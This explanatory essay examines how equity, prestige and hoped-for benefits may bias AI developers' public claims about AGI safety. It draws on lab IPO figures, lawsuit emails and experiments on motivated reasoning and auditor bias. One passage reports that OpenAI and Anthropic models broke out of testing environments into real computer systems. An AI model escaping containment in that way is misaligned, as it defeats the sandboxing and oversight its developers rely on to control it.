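# How money, prestige and hoped-for benefits shape AI developers' claims about AGI safety

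## What is the charge against AI developers' safety claims?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They know more about their own models than anyone else does, and much of what the public hears about AGI safety comes from them. They have a conflict of interest because they owe the public an impartial judgement but stand to gain a great deal if people believe AGI can be safe. The charge is that this conflict biases what they say about safety, usually towards reassurance.

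### AGI and safety measures

Safety measures are everything a developer does to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. They cover training, testing, monitoring and guarding the system, as well as rules for delaying or stopping its release. A feasibility claim is a statement that such measures can or cannot keep advanced AI under human control.

AGI is the less clearly defined term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some forecasters now mean a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, while others mean one that could carry on most professions as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching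 the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tests for this in ten domains, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57 percent.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that all the leading vendors promote their own interpretations of AGI, and mentions leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a figure of $100 billion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and thinks another year or two of current trends would probably bring it.

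A company that picks its own definition of AGI can tell investors it will arrive sooner or tell regulators it will arrive later, without any change in the technology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that rival parties know the term is disputed and use the dispute to their advantage. The claim "we can keep AGI safe" is therefore hard to check until the speaker has said what they mean by AGI.

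### Four kinds of claim

Developers make four quite different claims about danger, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from treating them as one.

Some say the danger is small. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now building his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. LeCun attributed the breakouts to leaky test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

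The "deluded" man in that headline is Amodei, who says the danger is real but manageable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described a dangerous passage for humanity and expressed a deep belief "in our ability to prevail". By September he had added a condition. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that if slowing down gave safety research even an extra year or two, "we could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

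A company may also claim that it can manage the danger itself. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says Anthropic has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading developers. This claim is about an organization, and it can be false even if the safety problem can be solved in principle. Anthropic has offered some evidence for it, including permanent access for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei argued for such evaluators on the grounds that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages and yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

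Developers also claim that the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023). This alone implies nothing about whether safety measures work. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported both remarks in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The second is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that Anthropic has the problem under control.

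### Yampolskiy's charge and Baum's

The best-known academic version of the charge comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys why people dismiss danger from AI. Several of the reasons are innocent, such as not having read the literature, or being an expert in building AI and assuming that this brings expertise in its safety. The last reason on his list is conflict of interest. He argues that people whose careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe and may need regulation or outside review. They fear, reasonably in his view, that any concession will bring extra costs, lost ground to competitors, a moratorium or a ban.

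He offered two precedents. Tobacco companies' representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe and did not cause cancer or addiction. Oil companies rejected concerns about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better". He then quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it is hard to make a man understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it."

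The precedents and Sinclair's remark describe different failings. According to Yampolskiy, the oil companies knew the truth and denied it, whereas the man in Sinclair's remark does not know the truth because his salary keeps him from learning it. An investigator could catch the oil companies by reading their internal memos, but this would not work on Sinclair's man, because his memos would match his press releases.

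Yampolskiy also measured nothing, so he did not show that researchers with more stock worry less about AI, or that their worry fell as their stock rose. He assumed that AI is dangerous, writing that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature and stay unconvinced. He then used motive to explain why the skeptics are wrong without showing that they are, and they could be right even if they have money at stake.

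To his credit, Yampolskiy declared his own interest, which is that a safety researcher gains when the field of AI safety flourishes. He also proposed that juries of scientists from outside the field judge particular claims. His view that developers carry the burden of proving their systems safe does not depend on anyone's motives. In a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) were more cautious on this point, saying that they could not in good faith judge whether any given skeptic had an ulterior motive.

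Seth Baum had worked out a more guarded version in 2018. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, he defined politicized skepticism as public doubt that aims at something other than a better understanding of the subject. His example was the tobacco industry, which set out in the 1950s to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, so that regulation would look premature. Fossil-fuel interests later copied this strategy, and Baum thought it could easily be applied to superintelligence. The corporations that might build it had a financial reason to avoid regulation, there was plenty of genuine doubt to exploit, and nobody could safely run an experiment to settle the matter. The people who know AI best are also the ones building it, whereas the harm from tobacco was studied mostly by outsiders. Baum compared this to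 leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

Baum found only hints of how far this had gone. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered when earlier AI booms collapsed, and the heads of Alphabet and Facebook had made skeptical remarks. However, a survey of 45 AGI projects had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum took no side on whether the skeptics were right. He also noted that a company might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, or praise its own safety design while casting doubt on a rival's.

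### Three incentives and four routes

Money is the most obvious incentive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions the developers' multi-billion-dollar valuations and growing pay packages, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Prestige, which is harder to measure, includes a researcher's standing among colleagues and the prospect of having built the most important machine in history.

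The remaining incentive is the hoped-for benefit to the world, about which Yampolskiy says little beyond warning that the payoff should not blind anyone. Google DeepMind's stated aim is AI that "benefits everyone", and Amodei hopes for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. This incentive may be harder to guard against than money, because people know they should distrust their own judgement when money depends on it, but few are as wary when they hope to cure diseases.

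Any of these could act on what the public hears by four routes.

The simplest charge is that developers lie, saying one thing while believing another. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has come close to making this charge. In July 2025 he said that many people in big companies "are downplaying the risk publicly", though he named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as someone who understands the risks and wants to act on them (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*).

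Motivated reasoning is when people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They sincerely believe what they say.

Selection can make a company's researchers less worried on average even if none of them changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and ten put it at 25 percent, for an average of 15 percent. If five of the more worried ones resign, the average among the rest falls to about 12 percent. People who think building AGI is reckless may never apply, which has the same effect.

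When worried employees stay silent, they still work at the company, but the public doesn't hear their concerns. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, according to Fortune (2025). A count of public statements by Google's senior scientists a year earlier would have missed his concern.

Each of these routes needs a different remedy. Penalties for false statements can deter lying but not sincere bad reasoning, and whistleblower protection helps only when someone is keeping quiet about a concern.

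### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse the same companies of exaggerating the danger. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also argues that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues more mildly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not", because a machine that could end civilization can presumably handle an office worker's email. Serazio allows that the risk may also be real.

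Anthropic has been criticized from both sides. On September 14, 2026, Olson (2026) published a column titled *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Seymour's article, which criticized the company from the opposite side, appeared two days later.

The two charges conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Critics who accuse developers of playing down danger mostly dispute that the danger is small or manageable, while those who accuse them of hype dispute that the technology is as powerful as developers say. A company could both overstate the power of its models and understate the difficulty of controlling them. Both sets of critics should expect developers to say that this is the most powerful technology in history and that they are the people to trust with it, because that is a good sales pitch.

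The two charges lead to different predictions about how alarmed developers will sound. If having a stake in AI pushes people towards reassurance, those with the most to gain should give the lowest estimates of danger, whereas if sounding alarmed benefits them, they should give the highest, at least in public. A critic who dismisses both LeCun's calm and Amodei's alarm as self-interested has an explanation that fits any claim and so predicts nothing. For either charge to be worth testing, critics have to say in advance whether they expect self-interest to make developers sound calm or alarmed.

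| Evidence | If stakes lead developers to play danger down | If developers play danger up to sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their risk estimates beside those of equally expert outsiders | Lower | Higher in public |
| Private messages beside public statements | More worry in private, if they are lying or keeping silent; no gap if they have persuaded themselves | Less worry in private |
| Statements by people who leave and give up their shares | More alarmed than before | Less alarmed than before |
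| What a company tells investors, when misleading them brings liability | More danger than in its publicity | Less danger than in its publicity |

Some often-cited evidence fits both the charge that companies play danger down and the charge that they talk it up. Fortune reported Hinton as saying that the big companies are lobbying for less regulation. A company that plays danger down would do that, but so would one that talks danger up to its customers and wants no interference. The history of the idea helps only a little more. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) pointed out that philosophers and scientists worried about superintelligence before technology companies took the subject up. The companies therefore did not invent the worry as a sales pitch, although they could still use it as one.

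Departures are more informative. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left two months before his shares would have vested, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes a sales motive less likely, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think but rejects the forecast.

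Comparing insiders with outsiders has a similar weakness, since the two groups differ in what they know as well as in what they own. A developer who gives a low estimate of the danger may be influenced by stock options or may have seen the safety measures work. One who gives a high estimate may be trying to sell the product or may have seen the measures fail. The best evidence would come from cases where people's financial stake changes but their knowledge doesn't, such as one person's estimates before and after selling shares, or experiments that give people identical facts and pay only some of them to prefer one answer.

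## What do developers stand to gain in money and standing?

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on November 19, 2026, put a market price on what its founders and staff own. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company first raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set that summer. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks running the sale had bought extra shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion, and that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had privately bought another $26 billion of shares. Nearly all of this money went to the company, while the personal fortunes are in the shares people kept.

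Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, less than 2 percent of their holdings, for roughly $280 million. Each still holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides this into options on 1.77 billion shares, which are rights to buy them at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which usually turn into shares if the holder stays long enough. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the total averages about $43.9 million per employee.

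The average is rough. Staff have to pay for their options, but at the average price of $2.91 a share given in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), this takes only about $5 billion off the total. The total also leaves out any shares that staff already own outright, and *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's gain at $430 billion. Holdings also vary widely. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million.

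Employees who aren't founders could sell only up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Lock-up agreements, which bar insiders from selling for a set period, cover the rest. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), more shares can be sold on December 15, on three days in January and February, and then in stages after each earnings report for about a year.

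### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26 percent of the new for-profit company, Microsoft got about 27 percent, and staff and other investors got the remaining 47 percent. That month, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. By March 2026 OpenAI was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That figure covers one year's pay, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's $43.9 million, which people built up over several years as the share price rose steeply.

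Sam Altman is an exception among the chief executives. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring gave him none. But he has other investments that can gain from OpenAI's business. For example, he was a large shareholder in Reddit when it signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024.

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for an IPO in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said the company had a lot to do first on safety and alignment, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, adds that he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public." OpenAI's staff now have to wait longer for a public market in their shares, but the delay is less of a burden than it would be at most companies, because OpenAI has been able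 to raise huge sums and let staff sell shares without going public.

At the other developers, people's wealth depends less directly on AGI. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which still earns most of its money from advertising. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so its former shareholders' wealth now also depends on rockets and satellites. Individual payments can still be very large. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from the start-up Character.AI and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer. In 2025 Meta offered one young researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Altman said that Meta had also offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was then trying to stop them leaving.

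Alphabet also gains when Anthropic, a rival of Google DeepMind, does well. Google and Amazon together own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice what its seven founders hold.

### Why shares bind people more tightly than a salary

An Anthropic researcher might have a salary of $500,000 and the average holding of $43.9 million in company shares. If the company delayed a model by three months for extra safety tests and the shares fell by 10 percent, the researcher's salary wouldn't change, but the holding would lose $4.4 million, or nearly nine years' pay. The founders can lose far more. When Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $88.30 on their second day of trading, amid a general fall in technology stocks, each founder lost about $2.1 billion on paper.

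Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to press the company. A lock-up protects outside investors by stopping insiders from selling just before bad news, but it also adds to this pressure, because an insider who hopes to sell in February has a reason to want any alarming test result to come out in March.

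Owning shares can also make people more careful. Employees who own shares in Anthropic would lose far more from an accident that ruined the company than employees who earn only a salary and can find another job. This incentive works best for accidents of moderate size. A share price can't fall below zero, so if a disaster does far more damage than the company is worth, people who own no shares bear most of the loss.

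On the day of the listing, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion to Tallarita's, saying that the money put Anthropic in a stronger position and "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing." He has a point, since a company with ample cash has the money to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, estimated from the company's filing that it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

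But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases alone would take more than six years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing fast, which requires better models to sell. OpenAI is in a similar position. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A salaried employee who favored a pause would be asking the company to keep paying for data centers it wasn't fully using.

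Anthropic tried to deal with the conflict by giving some power to people with no financial stake in the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", who can appoint a majority of the board. But the founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote. All seven acting together can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agrees, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees jointly overrule the trust. The founders and other shareholders could therefore remove the trustees if a safety decision threatened the share price badly enough.

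### The wish to be first

AI researchers have won the highest honors in science. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the one in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Whoever builds AGI first could reasonably expect similar honors.

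The best-known admission that the appeal of discovery influences AI researchers is Geoffrey Hinton's. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, describes his conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and wasn't hopeful about it, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

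He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. At a 1954 hearing over his security clearance, Oppenheimer had to explain why scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 stopped resisting it two years later. He said the 1949 design was poor, but the 1951 one was too good to argue with. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they build it and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

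Both men are often quoted as evidence that ambition blinds scientists to danger, and I don't think the quotations support that.

Hinton expected a bad outcome but carried on, so the appeal of discovery had affected what he did but not how he saw the danger. A scientist like that may warn honestly about a technology and still build it. Hinton later changed his conduct. When he left Google in 2023, The New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked about his work, but no longer did.

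Honors don't lead everyone to the same view of AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made private emails and notes public. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose.

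In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." A month later he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as a leading requirement. He wrote that researchers should be able to get rich, but that their gains should be "uncorrelated to what they build", which would remove some of the conflict of interest. He suggested giving them shares in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran. Altman had thus seen the conflict before OpenAI existed and had a sensible remedy for it, but ten years later OpenAI's staff were selling billions of dollars' worth of shares in OpenAI itself.

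By 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and had begun to distrust each other. Musk wanted initial control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told him in an email that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Brockman's private notes from that year, which became public in January 2026, include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares and that he said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

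These passages make it hard to believe that the founders cared only about humanity. Money doesn't seem to have been their only concern either, because they also worried in private about one man or one company controlling AGI. The passages are hardly a fair sample of what the founders wrote, since each side had good reason to publicize whatever embarrassed the other. The quarrel was over who would own and run OpenAI, and no founder admits in these passages to believing that AI was more dangerous than he was telling the public.

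A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not require jurors to decide whether money had affected anyone's judgement about safety.

### Money given up or promised away

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to philanthropic causes. If each founder's shares were worth $20 billion, each would keep about $4 billion. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that Amodei had already put 4.6 million shares, just under 2 percent of the total listed under his name, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them.

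A pledge like this weakens the suspicion that the founders want money to spend on themselves. It does much less to reduce their interest in a higher share price, because a founder who plans to give away $16 billion will have twice as much to give to good causes if the shares double.

Some people have turned money down outright. Besides Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Refusing a rival's offer is weaker evidence that someone puts principle ahead of money. Anthropic employees who turned Meta down in 2025 may have done so on principle, but staying also paid very well. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and after the IPO it was worth about $1.1 trillion, although nobody could have been sure of that rise when the employees chose to stay.

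These sums give developers a motive for bias, but they don't show that developers are biased. Altman has no equity in OpenAI and Amodei has $20 billion in Anthropic, yet both call AI dangerous, both have called for more caution, and both are still building it. If shareholdings determined what people said, the two should sound quite different. However, this compares only two people, and Altman also has his standing and his other investments to think about.

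In 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, Amodei and his future co-founder Chris Olah helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause harmful accidents. His Anthropic shares can't have caused that worry. They could have affected his later belief, repeated in a September 2026 essay, that it is possible "to build carefully and succeed commercially".

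## How can a stake change what an honest person believes?

Few people can make themselves believe something just because it would benefit them. If Amodei's shares affect his view that a company can build AGI carefully and still prosper, they must do so by affecting how he reasons, perhaps by making welcome evidence come to mind more easily or by making him check unwelcome evidence harder. Developers as a group can also be too optimistic even when each of them reasons well, because optimists are more likely to become developers.

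### Building a case for the wanted answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the standard account of the subject, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memory for facts and rules that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find enough. They don't notice that the search was lopsided, or that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity".

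In some of the experiments she reviewed, researchers led students to think that introversion helps people succeed. These students recalled more of their own introverted behavior, and recalled it faster, than students who had heard that extraversion helps. The extraverts among them rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. Wanting to have the favored trait changed how they saw themselves, but only within the limits of what they already knew about themselves.

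People's wishes can influence their beliefs more when the evidence is open to interpretation. Kunda cites a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on traits with one clear meaning. Each person could define sensitivity as whatever they were good at. When the researchers supplied a definition, the tendency weakened.

Claims about the safety of future AI are very open to interpretation. People disagree about what AGI is, and nobody can safely test whether it would stay under control. A developer can take "safe" to mean that a model refuses to help make weapons, that it follows instructions, or that it hasn't yet caused a disaster, depending on which of these the company's models do best. Whether a given model passed a given test last week is much less open to interpretation. If Kunda is right, a developer's test scores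 therefore deserve more trust than its forecasts. The same ambiguity also makes it easier for people who would like to find danger to conclude that it exists.

Critics of this line of research objected in the 1970s that a person may reach a convenient conclusion because it fits what he already believed, not because he wants it to be true. An engineer who has worked on a dozen releases without a catastrophe has some reason to expect the next one to go well, whether or not she has a financial stake in it. To separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of earlier beliefs, a researcher has to randomly assign who has a reason to want it.

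### Taking sides in a lawsuit

In a 1993 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same file on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one side, asked them to guess what the judge had awarded, and then had them negotiate in pairs.

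Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that the students on the motorcyclist's side guessed an award $14,527 higher on average than those on the driver's side did. That gap was nearly half the actual award of $30,560. The two sides also differed by $17,709 on what a fair settlement would be, and each remembered more of the arguments that favored it.

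Bluffing can't explain the gap, because the students knew that the other side would never see their guesses and that a close guess would earn a small bonus. Fooling themselves also cost them money. In a later version of the experiment, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that never did.

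The students gained nothing by guessing in their own favor, so having a side was enough to bias them. This matters for someone like Altman, who owns no shares in OpenAI but is clearly on its side.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) then varied when participants learned their roles. One group learned them before reading the file. The other group read the file, guessed the award and said what would be fair before learning which side they were on. The researchers expected more failed negotiations in the group that learned early. The reason, as Autor (2006) puts it in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

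*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that the bias was much smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the file. That is unsurprising, since people can hardly favor a side they don't yet have. But almost all the pairs in this group still settled quickly once they had sides to defend. The quick settlements are better evidence, because they suggest the students did not reinterpret the file after learning their sides.

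Bias seems to affect how people read evidence, and opinions they formed before taking a side hold up fairly well. Amodei was worried about accidents before Anthropic existed, but he and his staff learned nearly everything they know about how well the company's safety measures work after they had taken a side. The same is true of every other developer. Almost all the people with the best evidence about a company's safety first read that evidence as its employees.

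The experiments are less solid than their fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 study in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people learned their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, and they trace the drop in settlements entirely to people giving more weight to arguments on their own side, as Kunda's account would suggest. The direction of the bias is better established than its size, and nobody knows how the effect of a half-hour role in a classroom compares with that of years at a company and $43.9 million in shares.

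Self-serving bias seems to increase when a dispute is more complicated. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, gave some negotiators more background information about a labor dispute, and those negotiators' views of what was fair became more self-serving. A long safety report may similarly bias a reader with a stake in it, because it contains more material for building a case.

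### Why knowing about the bias doesn't cure it

Babcock and Loewenstein's group tried several ways to reduce the bias. They described it to participants in detail and tested them on whether they had understood. The participants then expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves would be immune. Having them write an essay for the other side didn't help either. Stark and Milyavsky mention a German experiment that offered 100 euros for an accurate prediction, which also had no effect.

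One remedy that did work in the 1997 experiment was to have some of the 98 business students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. With the list, the two sides' guesses differed by $4,676, compared with $21,783 without it, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent. When Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise with 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side, it reduced the bias in the students' predictions but not in their sense of what was fair. The researchers add that an earlier study of practicing lawyers with real cases found no benefit, possibly because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome.

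An executive who says "I know I have a conflict of interest, and I've allowed for it" may well be sincere, but on this evidence has probably not allowed for it enough. Publishing the best case against the company's own safety plan is more useful, although the result with practicing lawyers is a reason not to expect too much from it.

### One small concession at a time

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company hires and pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. They asked some auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and others to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for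 those who imagined working for the investor.

Eight points is a modest difference, and in the auditors' own valuations, the difference between the two groups could have been chance. Still, the only pressure on them was a sentence about who their client was. The researchers also ran experiments in which members of the public gave one valuation of a company openly and another in private, with a bonus if the private one was accurate. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that people believed what they had said in public.

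A small bias can grow if each decision sets the standard for the next. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and describe how it might develop over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly oversteps the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the previous year's decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done.

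This was their hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had not followed real auditors from year to year, but it is a plausible account of how someone who can't see the truth, like Upton Sinclair's man, could become someone who sees it and denies it, like Yampolskiy's oil executive.

The same sequence could plausibly happen at an AI company. A safety team approves a model despite one ambiguous test result. The next model does slightly worse on the same test, and blocking it would mean admitting that the team should not have approved the previous one. The team decides that the test was too strict. Each decision might be defensible by itself. The auditor has to follow published accounting rules, whereas AI developers write many of their own safety rules and can change them.

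An internal watchdog doesn't necessarily stop a stake from biasing people's judgment. Andersen's Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding its auditors to the rules, but top management overruled the group's advice on Enron.

Moore and colleagues also explain why investigators so often find no proof of deliberate bias. At hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a memo or email that showed an auditor knowingly distorting an audit, and the industry's lobbyists answered that no such evidence existed. If the bias is unconscious, nobody will have written that memo. For the same reason, the fact that the emails from Musk's lawsuit contain no confession has little bearing on whether OpenAI's founders persuaded themselves that their work was safe.

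### How optimists can end up building without anyone being biased

Real lawyers also overrate their own cases, but Spamann (2024) notes that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer may take a case because she already thinks it is strong. AI researchers also choose their employers, and a simple calculation shows how much difference such choices can make.

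Suppose the true risk that an AGI project ends in catastrophe is 20 percent. Several groups could build it, and each makes its own estimate of that risk. The estimates are unbiased, so they average 20 percent, but they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. About two-thirds fall between 12 and 28 percent. Now suppose that only the most optimistic group goes ahead.

On average, the lowest of five draws from a bell curve lies 1.16 standard deviations below the middle, and the lowest of 20 lies 1.87 below. The most optimistic of five groups will therefore put the risk at 20 − (1.16 × 8), or about 10.7 percent, and the most optimistic of 20 will put it at about 5 percent. With 20 groups, the builder the public hears from sincerely reports a quarter of the true risk, even though nobody has a conflict of interest or has made a mistake in reasoning.

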